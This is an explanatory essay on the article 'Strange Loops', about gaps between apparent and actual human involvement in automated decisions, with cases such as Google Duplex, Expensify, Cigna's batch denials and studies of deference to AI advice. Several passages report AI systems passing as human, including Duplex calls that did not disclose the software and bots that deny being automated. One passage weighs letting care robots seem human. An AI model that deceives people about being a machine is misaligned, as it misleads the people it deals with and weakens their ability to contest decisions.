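# "Strange Loops" by Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser: apparent and actual human involvement in automated decisions

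## What does "Strange Loops" claim, and what does it count as a human in the loop?

Many decisions about people now start with software, which may sort benefit claims, score loan applicants or flag social media posts. The software then either decides the case itself or passes it to a person, whom engineers and lawyers call a "human in the loop". Most of the argument about automated decisions has been over when there should be one. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) asked whether it matters if a human *appears* to be in charge of a decision, apart from whether one really is.

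"Strange Loops" is a 28-page article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal by three scholars from different disciplines. Kiel Brennan-Marquez taught law at the University of Connecticut. Karen Levy taught information science at Cornell and is both a sociologist and a lawyer, according to Data & Society's *Karen Levy* page. Daniel Susser, then at Penn State, is a philosopher by training, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Daniel Susser* page. They collected no data. The article draws distinctions, taking many of its examples from journalism, and the three say they mean to raise questions rather than resolve them.

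"Strange Loops" begins by setting aside two older questions. The first is whether human involvement improves results. For example, a program that learned from past cases to predict which pneumonia patients were in danger rated patients with asthma as low risk, because doctors had given those patients much better care and they had done better as a result. Relying on the program alone would have been a medical disaster, but its output was still useful to a doctor who made the final decision. The second question is whether human involvement serves values other than accuracy, such as dignity and legitimacy. Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson had previously argued that equality requires the person who judges and the person judged to be able to change places.

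Appearance can come apart from both. American judges must step aside when they are biased, and they must also step aside when they merely look biased, even if the ruling would have been the same. The authors' claim is that automated systems raise a similar issue: a gap between apparent and actual human involvement does harm of its own, both to the people who face the decisions and to public control over automation. (They call the gap "misalignment", which here has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values. "Mismatch" avoids the confusion.)

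### The definition

Earlier writers defined "human in the loop" very differently. Some applied the term only to systems that run by themselves in ordinary cases and let a person override obvious errors. Others counted everyone who designs, programs or supports a system as a human in its loop. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues reject this broader definition because it covers practically every system and so doesn't usefully distinguish between them.

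"Strange Loops" counts a human as in the loop when a machine does the first sorting of cases and a person then has "some degree of meaningful influence" over what happens to particular cases. The influence can be procedural, as when an official moves a file up the queue or decides which files deserve more attention. It can also affect the outcome, as when an official grants or refuses a benefit or settles how to justify the result. The power to override the machine is the strongest form of influence, but the definition doesn't require it. A "particular case" must have a concrete effect on a specific person, the affected party. There are therefore always three roles (machine, human in the loop, affected party), although one person can fill the last two, like a pilot who fights the aircraft's software.

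"Strange Loops" does not count people who write the code, design the product or supervise the machine's training as humans in the loop. It grants that their work matters, but excludes them because its concern is what happens to specific affected parties, and a programmer influences every case without making the decision in any particular one.

"Strange Loops" requires only some meaningful influence in its definition of a human in the loop. Its wording elsewhere is stricter. The introduction raises the question of whether humans have "ultimate authority" over decisions, and a later passage describes the human in the loop as the person who ultimately decides the affected party's fate. A caseworker who can move a file up the queue but cannot change the result would fit the definition but not that description. Who counts depends almost entirely on the word "meaningful", for which the paper supplies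 no test. According to one footnote, the paper's framing follows European data protection law, and another footnote mentions criteria that Ben Wagner had proposed.

### Two questions, four combinations

"Strange Loops" classifies automated decisions by whether a human is actually involved and whether one appears to be, which gives a table with four cells. Most earlier writers had considered only whether a human was involved.

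| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | *Manifest humanity*: a doctor who uses imaging software to help with a diagnosis | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a chatbot that passes for a person; a clerk with no power to make exceptions |
| **No human appears to be in the loop** | *Faux automation*: a delivery robot that seems to steer itself while someone abroad directs it | *Full automation*: routine low-stakes enforcement; a lottery |

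In manifest humanity and full automation, apparent human involvement matches actual human involvement. "Strange Loops" says full automation suits rote, uncontroversial enforcement. It says full automation can also suit some decisions where the stakes are so high that nobody wants a person's opinion about who deserves what. Its example comes from the law of the sea, where drawing lots may be the best of the bad options if one passenger must go overboard to save the rest. Either arrangement can be wrong for a given decision, but the paper covers both quickly because neither misleads anybody.

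In design, a skeuomorph is a feature kept for its appearance after it has lost its function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. In skeuomorphic humanity, the human involvement is only apparent, and this can happen in two different ways.

In one kind of case, a machine seems human. The article's main example is Google Duplex, a service that telephones businesses to book appointments for its users. Leviathan and Matias (2018) announced it in *Google Duplex*, explaining that its speech included "hmm"s and "uh"s partly to cover processing time, and that conversations with these hesitations sounded more natural in Google's user studies. In the first demonstrations, Duplex did not identify itself as software to the people who answered the phone. After critics objected, Google promised that a later version would.

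In the other, the human is perfectly real and has no power. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who turns a driver away because the driver's insurance card is on a phone and the rules require paper. The clerk's presence suggests that a good enough argument might work. It won't, because the clerk has no authority to depart from the rules. (Connecticut later began to accept digital cards, which, the authors remark, made the inhuman system more forgiving without making it any more human.)

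The clerk is an awkward example, though. The article describes this cell as one where "a machine actually has full control", but the clerk need not be applying a machine's decision at all. People wrote the paper-card rule, and an office with no computers could enforce it just as rigidly. A nominal reviewer, an official who formally approves a machine's decisions without any real influence on them, would fit better. Such reviewers have since become central to the debate about human oversight, but the article gives no worked example of one and discusses the idea mainly in the two footnotes about European law and Wagner.

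### Hidden people

Faux automation is the reverse illusion, in which a system looks automatic but people do some or most of the work out of sight. The writer Astra Taylor had already named this "fauxtomation". The standard early example is the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine from the eighteenth century with a human player hidden inside. Amazon borrowed the name for its online marketplace, where people do tiny tasks, such as labelling images, for small payments.

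Expensify, which makes expense-report software, used that marketplace. It advertised "SmartScan" as an automated feature that could read the merchant, date and price from a photograph of a receipt. In November 2017 a Mechanical Turk worker, Rochelle LaPlante, noticed Expensify receipts among the tasks. Quartz reported that they included an Uber receipt with the passenger's name and route, and a hotel invoice from Riyadh with the guest's bank account number. The chief executive, David Barrett, replied that the tasks were part of a test and affected fewer than 0.00004% of users. (Quartz put the user base at 4.5 million, so that would be about two people, which is hard to reconcile with the variety of receipts that workers described.) He also acknowledged that Expensify had used Mechanical Turk as early as 2009 and had replaced those workers in 2012 with a private human workforce. According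 to Business Insider's *Expensify CEO says its 'automated' service is 'proud' to use humans* (2017), he regarded the human reviewers as an asset and said the company had never meant to hide them.

"Strange Loops" uses the blood-testing company Theranos as an example of a machine that was mostly for show. Theranos promised hundreds of tests from a few drops of blood on its own Edison device, while technicians ran the tests behind the scenes on equipment bought from competitors. This is a doubtful case of faux automation, because under the article's definition the hidden humans must exercise discretion, and nothing in the story suggests that the technicians had any discretion over patients' results. The company was largely hiding other machines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) that Theranos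 ran the vast majority of patient tests on commercial analyzers made by other manufacturers.

A plainer example is the Kiwibot, a small four-wheeled robot that delivered food on the Berkeley campus. Kiwibots seemed to find their own way, but workers in Colombia were sending each one directions every five to ten seconds. The company called this "parallel autonomy", and it saved money because a robot with a human guide doesn't need sophisticated sensors.

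Duplex belongs here too, which makes it the article's most interesting example. A year after the launch, reporters tried the service for The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). One call reached a Thai restaurant under the caller ID "Google Assistant". The caller, who had an Irish accent, laughed and said no when asked whether he was a robot. This was true, as he worked in a call center. Google told the reporters that about 25% of Duplex calls started with a human, and that a human stepped in at some point on about 15% of those that started with the machine. A person therefore took part in roughly 36% of calls (25%, plus 15% of the other 75%). The newspaper concluded that Duplex was "still largely operated by humans", but its only evidence for that was its own four successful bookings, three of which people had made. By Google's figures, people took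 part in a minority of calls, though a large one for a product whose launch demonstrations had featured only the machine.

The two illusions affected different people. A restaurant might mistake the software for a human caller, while a user who had asked an app for a table had good reason to think software was making the call even when a person was. The first illusion had weakened by 2019, since the system introduced itself as Google's automated booking service in the one fully automated booking that the reporters witnessed.

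### Why the authors expected mismatches to last

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues doubted that systems would settle into the two honest cells, where apparent and actual human involvement match. Even where a machine can do the whole job, some users will dislike having no human involved, so companies and agencies that want people to adopt the system have a reason to make it look as though someone is. "Strange Loops" illustrates this with an old marketing story, which it acknowledges may be apocryphal. Cake mix that needed only water sold poorly because home bakers did not feel they had baked anything. General Mills then changed the recipe so that the baker added fresh eggs, and sales rose sharply.

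Their other reason was that full automation was easy to sell but hard to build, so developers who could not yet deliver it would market a hybrid as fully automated, on the promise that the people behind it would one day be unnecessary. Other sources support this. Quartz observed that venture capitalists were much less eager to fund technology that ran partly on human labour. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist whose remarks appear in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*, said that some companies seem to treat the human workers as an interim step while the automation improves.

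The examples "Strange Loops" gives for this second reason reflect the technology of 2019. The article said that understanding words in context was still difficult for computers, and that companies generally left the recognition of text and images to people. As of December 2026, commercial AI models do all of this routinely, so transcribing a receipt or booking a table by phone no longer requires a hidden person.

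Katzenbach, Pentzold and Viejo Otero (2024), in *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges*, would dispute the conclusion that the hidden people are becoming unnecessary. From case studies of supermarket self-checkouts and social media moderation, they argue that human work is a permanent part of automated systems, not a stopgap. That may well be right about automation as a whole, because people can move on to whatever the machine still gets wrong. But it gives little reason to think that any particular task, such as transcription, will continue to need people.

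The point about users' dislike of empty offices holds up better now, because it never depended on machines being weak. A more fluent machine is easier to pass off as a person, so if the balance between the two mismatches has shifted since 2019, it has probably shifted toward skeuomorphic humanity.

### Where the model strains

The table records apparent and actual human involvement each as a yes or a no, but real systems often fall in between. *Strange Loops* concedes in a footnote that people can be more or less in the loop, and that users can know a human is present while misjudging what that human does, but it leaves these distinctions out for simplicity. According to *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It*, a New York Times report, employees in Medellín at first steered each Kiwibot along its whole path by remote control, and later only set and adjusted way points.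 The robots stayed in the same cell of the table even though the human share of the work fell a good deal. Leaving out users' misjudgment of the human's role is a more serious omission, because an applicant at a government office usually knows that an official exists but can't see whether the official is able to change anything.

Several of the examples also fail the article's own definition. Its examples of faux automation include Amazon employees who listened to recordings from Alexa, the company's voice assistant, to improve the software. But those employees decided nobody's case, and the definition excludes work on improving a system. The article's examples of manifest humanity include most traditional court proceedings, where no machine sorts the cases first. Content moderation fits the definition much better. Software flags a post, a hidden reviewer decides whether it stays up, and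 the person who wrote it lives with the result. The misfits don't undermine the distinction between appearance and reality, which can be drawn for chatbots and robots as easily as for benefit decisions, but they do mean that the table covers a wider and vaguer set of things than the definition suggests.

"Strange Loops" mostly discusses how human involvement appears to the user or the affected party, and allows that some users know more than others. But the same system can look different to different audiences at the same time. Leviathan and Matias wrote in the 2018 announcement that Duplex would hand calls it could not complete to a human operator, so anyone who read that far knew about the operators a year before the newspaper's test. A Kiwibot employee told Quinn, a Voice of America reporter, about the team in Colombia "sitting around with joysticks", but a student who met the robot on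 the pavement would not have known about them.

Sometimes the operator is the one who doesn't know how the system works. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, in which pilots tried unsuccessfully to override the aircraft's software, and they count the pilots as both affected parties and, apparently, humans in the loop. A congressional investigation later found that Boeing counted on pilots to correct any malfunction of MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, although most of them did not know that MCAS existed (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The table has no category for people who are expected to correct software they don't know about. Boeing also withheld a simulator result from the regulator, its customers and the pilots. One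 of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, rather than the four seconds or less assumed in federal guidelines.

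## Why does it matter whether a human only seems to decide?

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that a mismatch between apparent and actual human involvement causes harm through confusion. People misunderstand what they are dealing with, so they object to the wrong thing or don't object at all.

### Harm to individuals

When a human only appears to decide, like the motor-vehicle clerk, the harm is false hope. "Strange Loops" calls this a "bait-and-switch", because the human face calms people but offers them no real recourse. Levy and Tim Hwang had earlier written about "theaters of volition", such as elevator and crosswalk buttons that do nothing except make people feel in control. A powerless official has a similar effect, and someone busy pleading with the official may miss the deadline for a real appeal.

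Hidden human work does other kinds of damage. If a social media platform seems to remove posts with software, users will blame the software for human reviewers' mistakes. They may then demand less automation when more of it would have helped. Hiding human involvement also harms privacy. Amazon marketed one of its Alexa devices for the bedroom, where people who accept software processing their speech may strongly object to an employee listening. Finally, companies can treat hidden workers badly without their customers noticing. The authors cite estimates that workers on Mechanical Turk earned about $2 an hour on average, and reports that content moderators had to look at gruesome material with inadequate support.

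The mismatch fully explains the loss of privacy, since the user was wrong about who was listening and would have acted differently had they known. It explains low pay less well, because businesses that buy work on Mechanical Turk know that people do it, and the pay is still low. Secrecy spares a company some awkward questions from customers, but ending it would not by itself raise wages.

### Harm to public control

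The collective argument is that the public can't sensibly decide how far to automate something if it is wrong about how much is already automated. When a human only seems to be deciding, people can come to accept automation that they would have opposed if they had noticed it. When human workers are hidden, automation looks better than it is, so people misjudge what it costs and what it can do. In both cases they are likely to choose the wrong remedy. There is also often no neutral way to define the problem. "Strange Loops" argues that whether a benefits office has too much automation, or just too little openness about it, is a political question that the public should settle.

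"Strange Loops" compares these cases with those of judges who must step aside merely because they look biased, and it quotes *Caperton v. Massey*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. A coal company's chairman had spent about $3 million to help elect a judge who then heard the company's appeal. The Court itself ruled against the judge's participation because the risk of real bias was too high. The quoted words come instead from its description of the stricter codes of conduct that most states apply, under which the appearance of impropriety is enough. Those codes exist to protect people's faith in the courts.

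The reasoning behind the recusal rule is harder to apply to automation than "Strange Loops" suggests. The rule can remove a judge who looks more biased than he is, whereas a nominal reviewer looks more involved in the decision than he is. If the only aim were to protect people's faith in the system, a convincing appearance of human involvement would serve it rather well. The objection to skeuomorphic humanity therefore has to rest on the deception itself or on the lost chance to contest a decision, and the recusal rule doesn't establish either.

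### Six situations

Whether and how to fix a mismatch between apparent and actual human involvement depends on which cell of the table the system should be in. "Strange Loops" considers three possible ideals for each mismatch.

| What would be ideal | A human only appears to decide now | A human decides out of sight now |
|---|---|---|
| Open automation | Chatbots that pass as people | Processing of campaign-finance records |
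| Open human judgment | Systems that need a human put back | Content moderation |
| The mismatch itself | A care robot that seems human | Perhaps something like a firing squad or an unsigned court opinion |

A chatbot may be acceptable as a machine, in which case only the impression that it is human needs correcting. Disclosure laws aim to correct it. "Strange Loops" cites a warning from Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo that bots can still do harm under such laws, for example by denying that they are automated or claiming to represent the tax authorities.

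Putting a human back into the process is harder. The company or agency that automated the work usually has to pay for it, and even people who agree that a human is necessary will disagree about where to put one, what kind of oversight to require and who should do it. Lawmakers can also restrict the automation directly, as proposed bans on certain robocalls would.

"Strange Loops" argues that it may be right for a care robot to seem human, because ill or elderly patients may benefit from care that feels human even if a machine provides it. The paper also discusses a family who objected in 2019 when a doctor used the video screen on a hospital robot to tell a patient that he was dying. The family thought such news should come from a person in the room. The paper takes this as a reason to keep a human messenger even where a machine makes the prediction. That seems right, but a messenger who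 openly delivers a machine's finding deceives nobody, so the example does little to justify a robot that passes for human.

The campaign-finance example of hidden human work comes from a 2018 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, which found widespread errors in US Senate campaign records. The errors arose because people had mislabelled images that a company called Captricity was preparing for automated processing. Full automation might be the best way to handle such records, but until it works, the public has an interest in knowing what hidden adjustments people are making. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser also see a legitimate temporary use for hidden human work in "Wizard of Oz" experiments, where a researcher secretly operates a system to learn how people would use a finished version.

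Content moderation is different because "Strange Loops" favors keeping human judgment and making it visible. The paper argues that people are entitled to know how the world they live in works, and that when humans judge, we nearly always care which humans they are. People can't ask who is judging if moderation appears to be done by a machine.

"Strange Loops" admits that it is hard to imagine a case where hidden human judgment would be ideal, and offers two loose analogies. In a firing squad, nobody can tell who fired the fatal shot, and one rifle traditionally holds blanks. In a *per curiam* opinion, a court rules without naming the judge who wrote the decision. Neither is really faux automation, because only the identity of the particular person is secret. Everyone knows that people fired the rifles and that judges wrote the opinion.

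"Strange Loops" doesn't claim that a mismatch between apparent and actual human involvement is always wrong. Its reply to anyone who defends a particular deception is that nobody can weigh the harms against the benefits without knowing that the deception exists. This argument is strong against deceiving the public but weaker against deceiving a particular patient, because a legislature could debate care robots openly and then allow them to pass as human at the bedside.

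### Honesty without recourse

Suppose the clerk at the motor-vehicle office begins by saying "I cannot change this." The driver is no longer deceived but still can't register the car. Making the clerk's apparent role match his actual one therefore doesn't guarantee a chance to contest the decision, which was a large part of the individual argument. The clerk's honesty lets the driver stop arguing and look for a supervisor or a court, but that only helps if somebody else has the power to act. An office that openly decides by machine and lets people appeal to a human would treat the driver better than one with an honest clerk and no appeal.

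In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looked for a general justification for such a right and didn't find one. He considered accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in participating and hearing reasons, the complaint that machines neither reason nor treat people as individuals, and wider social harms. He would usually give people a different right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which he expects to address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

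Huq's view is compatible with most of "Strange Loops". He asks whether a human should decide, while Brennan-Marquez and colleagues ask whether people can tell who does. An agency could adopt a well-calibrated machine and do what they object to by making a powerless official appear to decide. Claimants would also find it hard to exercise Huq's right there, since those who believe the official decided have no reason to ask about the machine's calibration.

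His argument counts against putting humans back as a default remedy, because they may make more mistakes. If pretending that humans were deciding had kept Flint's residents content with the better tool, the deception would have helped the city find more bad pipes. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list several reasons why people prefer human deciders even where algorithms do better, including a desire for control and a tendency to forgive human errors more easily. Officials who regard this preference as a mistake will be tempted to get around it by making it look as if a human decides. The reply in "Strange Loops" about public deliberation applies here, since residents can't judge a trade between honesty and accuracy that officials have already made in secret.

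### What job seekers want from a human

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much people care about who decides. They gave 1,919 US job seekers eight choices each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants were wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, an appeal to a human, or an independent bias audit.

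Adding a human decision-maker made respondents about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had nearly the same effect, at 28.5 points. An appeal added about 16 points and a bias audit about 7. Respondents cared about accuracy, as Huq would hope, but it was not all they cared about.

The comparison that matters most for "Strange Loops" is between two kinds of human involvement. In the first, the AI made suggestions and a human decided. In the second, the AI screened applicants and a human chose only among those who passed, so no human considered the applicants whom the software rejected. Respondents rated the second arrangement 26 points higher than a system in which AI decided alone, nearly as large a gain as the 29 points for the first. An employer could apparently get most of the approval that comes with human involvement without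 having a human consider everyone who is rejected. Respondents may not have thought through what the short descriptions implied, but real applicants often have no more information than that.

Applicants didn't value an appeal more when the system made more mistakes, which is odd if people want appeals only to correct errors. Wang and colleagues think applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake. That fits the claim in "Strange Loops" that mismatch can injure people's dignity as well as their interests. But applicants may instead have doubted that appeals to an error-prone employer would work. Wang and colleagues also remark that applicants can invoke an appeal but not a nominal human.

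In the same survey, belief that AI hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85 on a five-point scale, while willingness to apply to employers that use it averaged 3.24. People will apply to employers whose methods they doubt, so a steady flow of applications doesn't show that the public accepts the system. The respondents were stating preferences about hypothetical employers, and they came from an online panel that doesn't represent all US job seekers.

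### Experiments that change the label

Other researchers have kept the treatment the same and changed only what people believe about its source. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described emotional situations and received replies. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers labelled some as human and some as AI. Participants rated the human-labelled replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mostly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

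Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. They used relationship advice written by humans and by GPT-4, and varied the label independently of the true author. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on any of four ratings. In the second, with 500 participants, they repeated the label on every page with an icon. Advice labelled as human then scored higher than advice labelled as AI on overall quality (3.91 against 3.60 out of 5) and on emotional empathy (3.41 against 3.08). The label changed quality ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation, half as much as the true author did, and participants rated GPT-4's advice higher than the human advice.

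The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that Rubin's participants received replies about their own situations, while Festor's judged advice for an imagined breakup. Who comforts you probably matters more when you are the one in distress. But the two teams also measured empathy differently, and Festor and colleagues deliberately picked texts that readers had found especially human.

These results apply most directly to the care robot. Rubin's findings support letting it seem human, because the same words comfort people more when they think a person wrote them. Festor's suggest that this may often be unnecessary. In their first experiment, which labelled these sources truthfully, AI advice scored 3.91 for quality and human advice scored 3.64. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants in four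 studies choose between truthfully labelled human and AI replies. Participants tended to choose the human replies, but rated the AI replies more highly when they chose those. A patient might therefore do well with an openly artificial carer and still want a person, which is a reason to let patients choose instead of making the robot seem human.

The classic experiment on chatbot disclosure dates from the same year as "Strange Loops". In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. About half played against a bot and the rest against a person, and the researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner. People cooperated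 more with bots they were told were human than with real humans. When they were told their partner was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. The researchers also told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

The same experiment included a small case of faux automation. The researchers told 180 participants that their partner was a bot when it was actually a person. Participants cooperated less with partners they were told were bots, whether or not this was true. Users as well as employers may therefore treat hidden workers worse, which gives some support to the authors' wish to make content moderators visible.

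Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also noted that a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances. Such a policy could satisfy the demand in "Strange Loops" for public deliberation, but it might destroy the benefit that justified it. Rubin's participants found human-labelled replies less empathic when they suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped with them. Patients who knew that care robots could legally pose as people would have reason to doubt their human carers as well.

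None of these label experiments involved a benefit claim or any other decision with serious consequences. The hiring survey is more relevant to systems that may need human involvement restored, but nobody's job was at stake in it.

### Hidden workers at Nate

A clear recent case of alleged faux automation is Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete online purchases with a single tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York announced criminal fraud charges against its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The SEC (2025) brought a parallel civil case, alleging that he raised over $42 million by misleading investors about the company's use of AI. According to the indictment, as quoted by GMA Network, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine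 call center completed purchases by hand, and Saniger concealed this by calling the automation data a trade secret. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025).

If the allegations are true, Nate resembles the campaign-finance example, since few shoppers would want a stranger's judgment in their checkout and full automation was plausibly the ideal. Nate would also illustrate the collective argument well, because hidden labour made the technology look far more advanced than it was and attracted investment. But both legal cases concern what Saniger told investors. The shoppers and the contractors who processed their orders had their own reasons to want the truth.

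## How can a reviewer who decides be told from one who only signs?

"Strange Loops" gives no test for "meaningful" influence, but it mentions criteria by Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, that can serve as a first attempt at one. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) used the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are automatic in all but form because the human involved only rubber-stamps the decisions.

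One of Wagner's examples is the police officer who searches air passengers picked out by software. In theory the officer can ignore the software, but Wagner thought this very unlikely in practice, partly because police forces also use the searches to check and adjust the program. The officer is still personally liable for mistakes. Another example is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control, which is too slow for most emergencies.

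Wagner proposed seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation:

1. Time: the less time a person has for each case, the more likely it is that the person only signs.
2. Qualification: an unqualified person is less able to question the machine.
3. Liability: heavy legal liability suggests that the person is there to take the blame.
4. Support: help with demanding work, such as psychological support for people who view disturbing material, is a good sign.
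5. Adaptation: it is a bad sign if the person has to fit in with the system instead of the other way round.
6. Information: the person needs access to everything relevant to a correct decision.
7. Agency: the person must have the authority to change the decision and must regularly use it.

Wagner set no thresholds for his seven criteria and didn't say how to weigh them against each other. Liability is the least reliable of the seven, since surgeons carry a lot of it and nobody thinks they are rubber stamps. Wagner also wrote that people with more agency should accept more liability, so the warning sign is liability without control. It also matters what a reviewer is liable for. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported research finding that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. That risk gives doctors a good reason not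 to overrule the machine, even when they have the authority to do so.

Wagner's remaining example, Facebook's content moderators, fits poorly with "Strange Loops", which treats moderation as real human judgment that companies should make visible. Wagner says the moderators had a few seconds per post and were so constrained by software that they could hardly be called decision-makers. He suspected that Facebook kept them partly to suggest that humans had some control. If he was right, publicising the moderators would replace one mismatch with the other, because users who had thought a machine was deciding would now overestimate how much people decide.

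### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A well-documented case of apparently nominal review comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. Cigna kept a list of the illnesses for which it accepted each test or treatment. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year.

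Patients received letters signed by a medical director. In one, Cigna told Nick van Terheyden, a physician, that it would not pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favor seven months after the test.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that the system was created to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its statement in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

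According to a ProPublica follow-up republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, Cigna dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. That is 200 times the PxDx average, but medical directors still complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

ProPublica did not establish how many of the PxDx denials were wrong; the 5% figure in its report is Cigna's estimate of how many people would appeal. According to the health plans in the lawsuit that followed, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and a patient who reads that will expect a doctor to have considered the claim. A defender of the system could say that a doctor has nothing to add when a policy doesn't cover a test for a given diagnosis. The medical director would then be much like the motor-vehicle clerk who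 enforces the paper-card rule, but the patient would still have been led to expect a doctor's judgment.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss the lawsuit. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let some plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna argued that it met the plan's requirement because doctors control PxDx. Drozd rejected an interpretation that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was assessing only the allegations, so he has not found that the doctors failed to review claims. The case is still some way from trial. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed a schedule, running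 until March 2027, for arguing over whether it can be a class action.

Cigna's argument has some merit, because a doctor's signature was a step in each denial. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call human involvement constitutive when the system cannot produce a decision without it, and corrective when the system produces decisions by default and the human can step in to stop or change them. A mandatory sign-off is therefore constitutive, even if it is routine.

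Cigna's doctors were in the loop by that definition, but not by the one in "Strange Loops" if ProPublica's account is right, because they had no influence on which claims Cigna denied. A company can therefore truthfully say that a doctor approves every denial even when the approval makes no difference to anyone's claim. Baum and Laux distinguish a person's causal position from whether that person has the capacity, information and authority to use it well.

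### Reviewers who were free to disagree

Even people who look at the case and can overrule the machine often go along with it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with heart sounds. Each of their 48 participants classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. (The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.) They could replay a recording as often as they liked and give any answer. The researchers told participants the AI had scored 96% in validation, but had edited its advice by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

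Their accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone, and in the later blocks they did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it. Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

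Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's advice. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think for themselves. Overall it did not improve accuracy. In the last block, participants who judged first got only 52% right, about chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their first answers had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, but they had been giving up correct answers because the AI disagreed.

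Deferring to the AI is sensible as long as it really is right 96% of the time. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with it, and their mistakes are independent. The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 19.2% of cases (0.96 × 0.2), while the reverse happens in 3.2% (0.04 × 0.8), so the AI is right in six out of seven disagreements. The participants' mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure, and they were never told the right answers. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants lost confidence in their own first judgments, although those judgments were about as good as before.

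The experiment was artificial. Participants had no patient in front of them and little other clinical information, and few real systems decline from 90% to zero within 40 cases. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, and they can't say how much this mismatch contributed to the result. It probably wasn't the main problem for the group that judged first, because their unaided answers were based on the same mismatched recordings.

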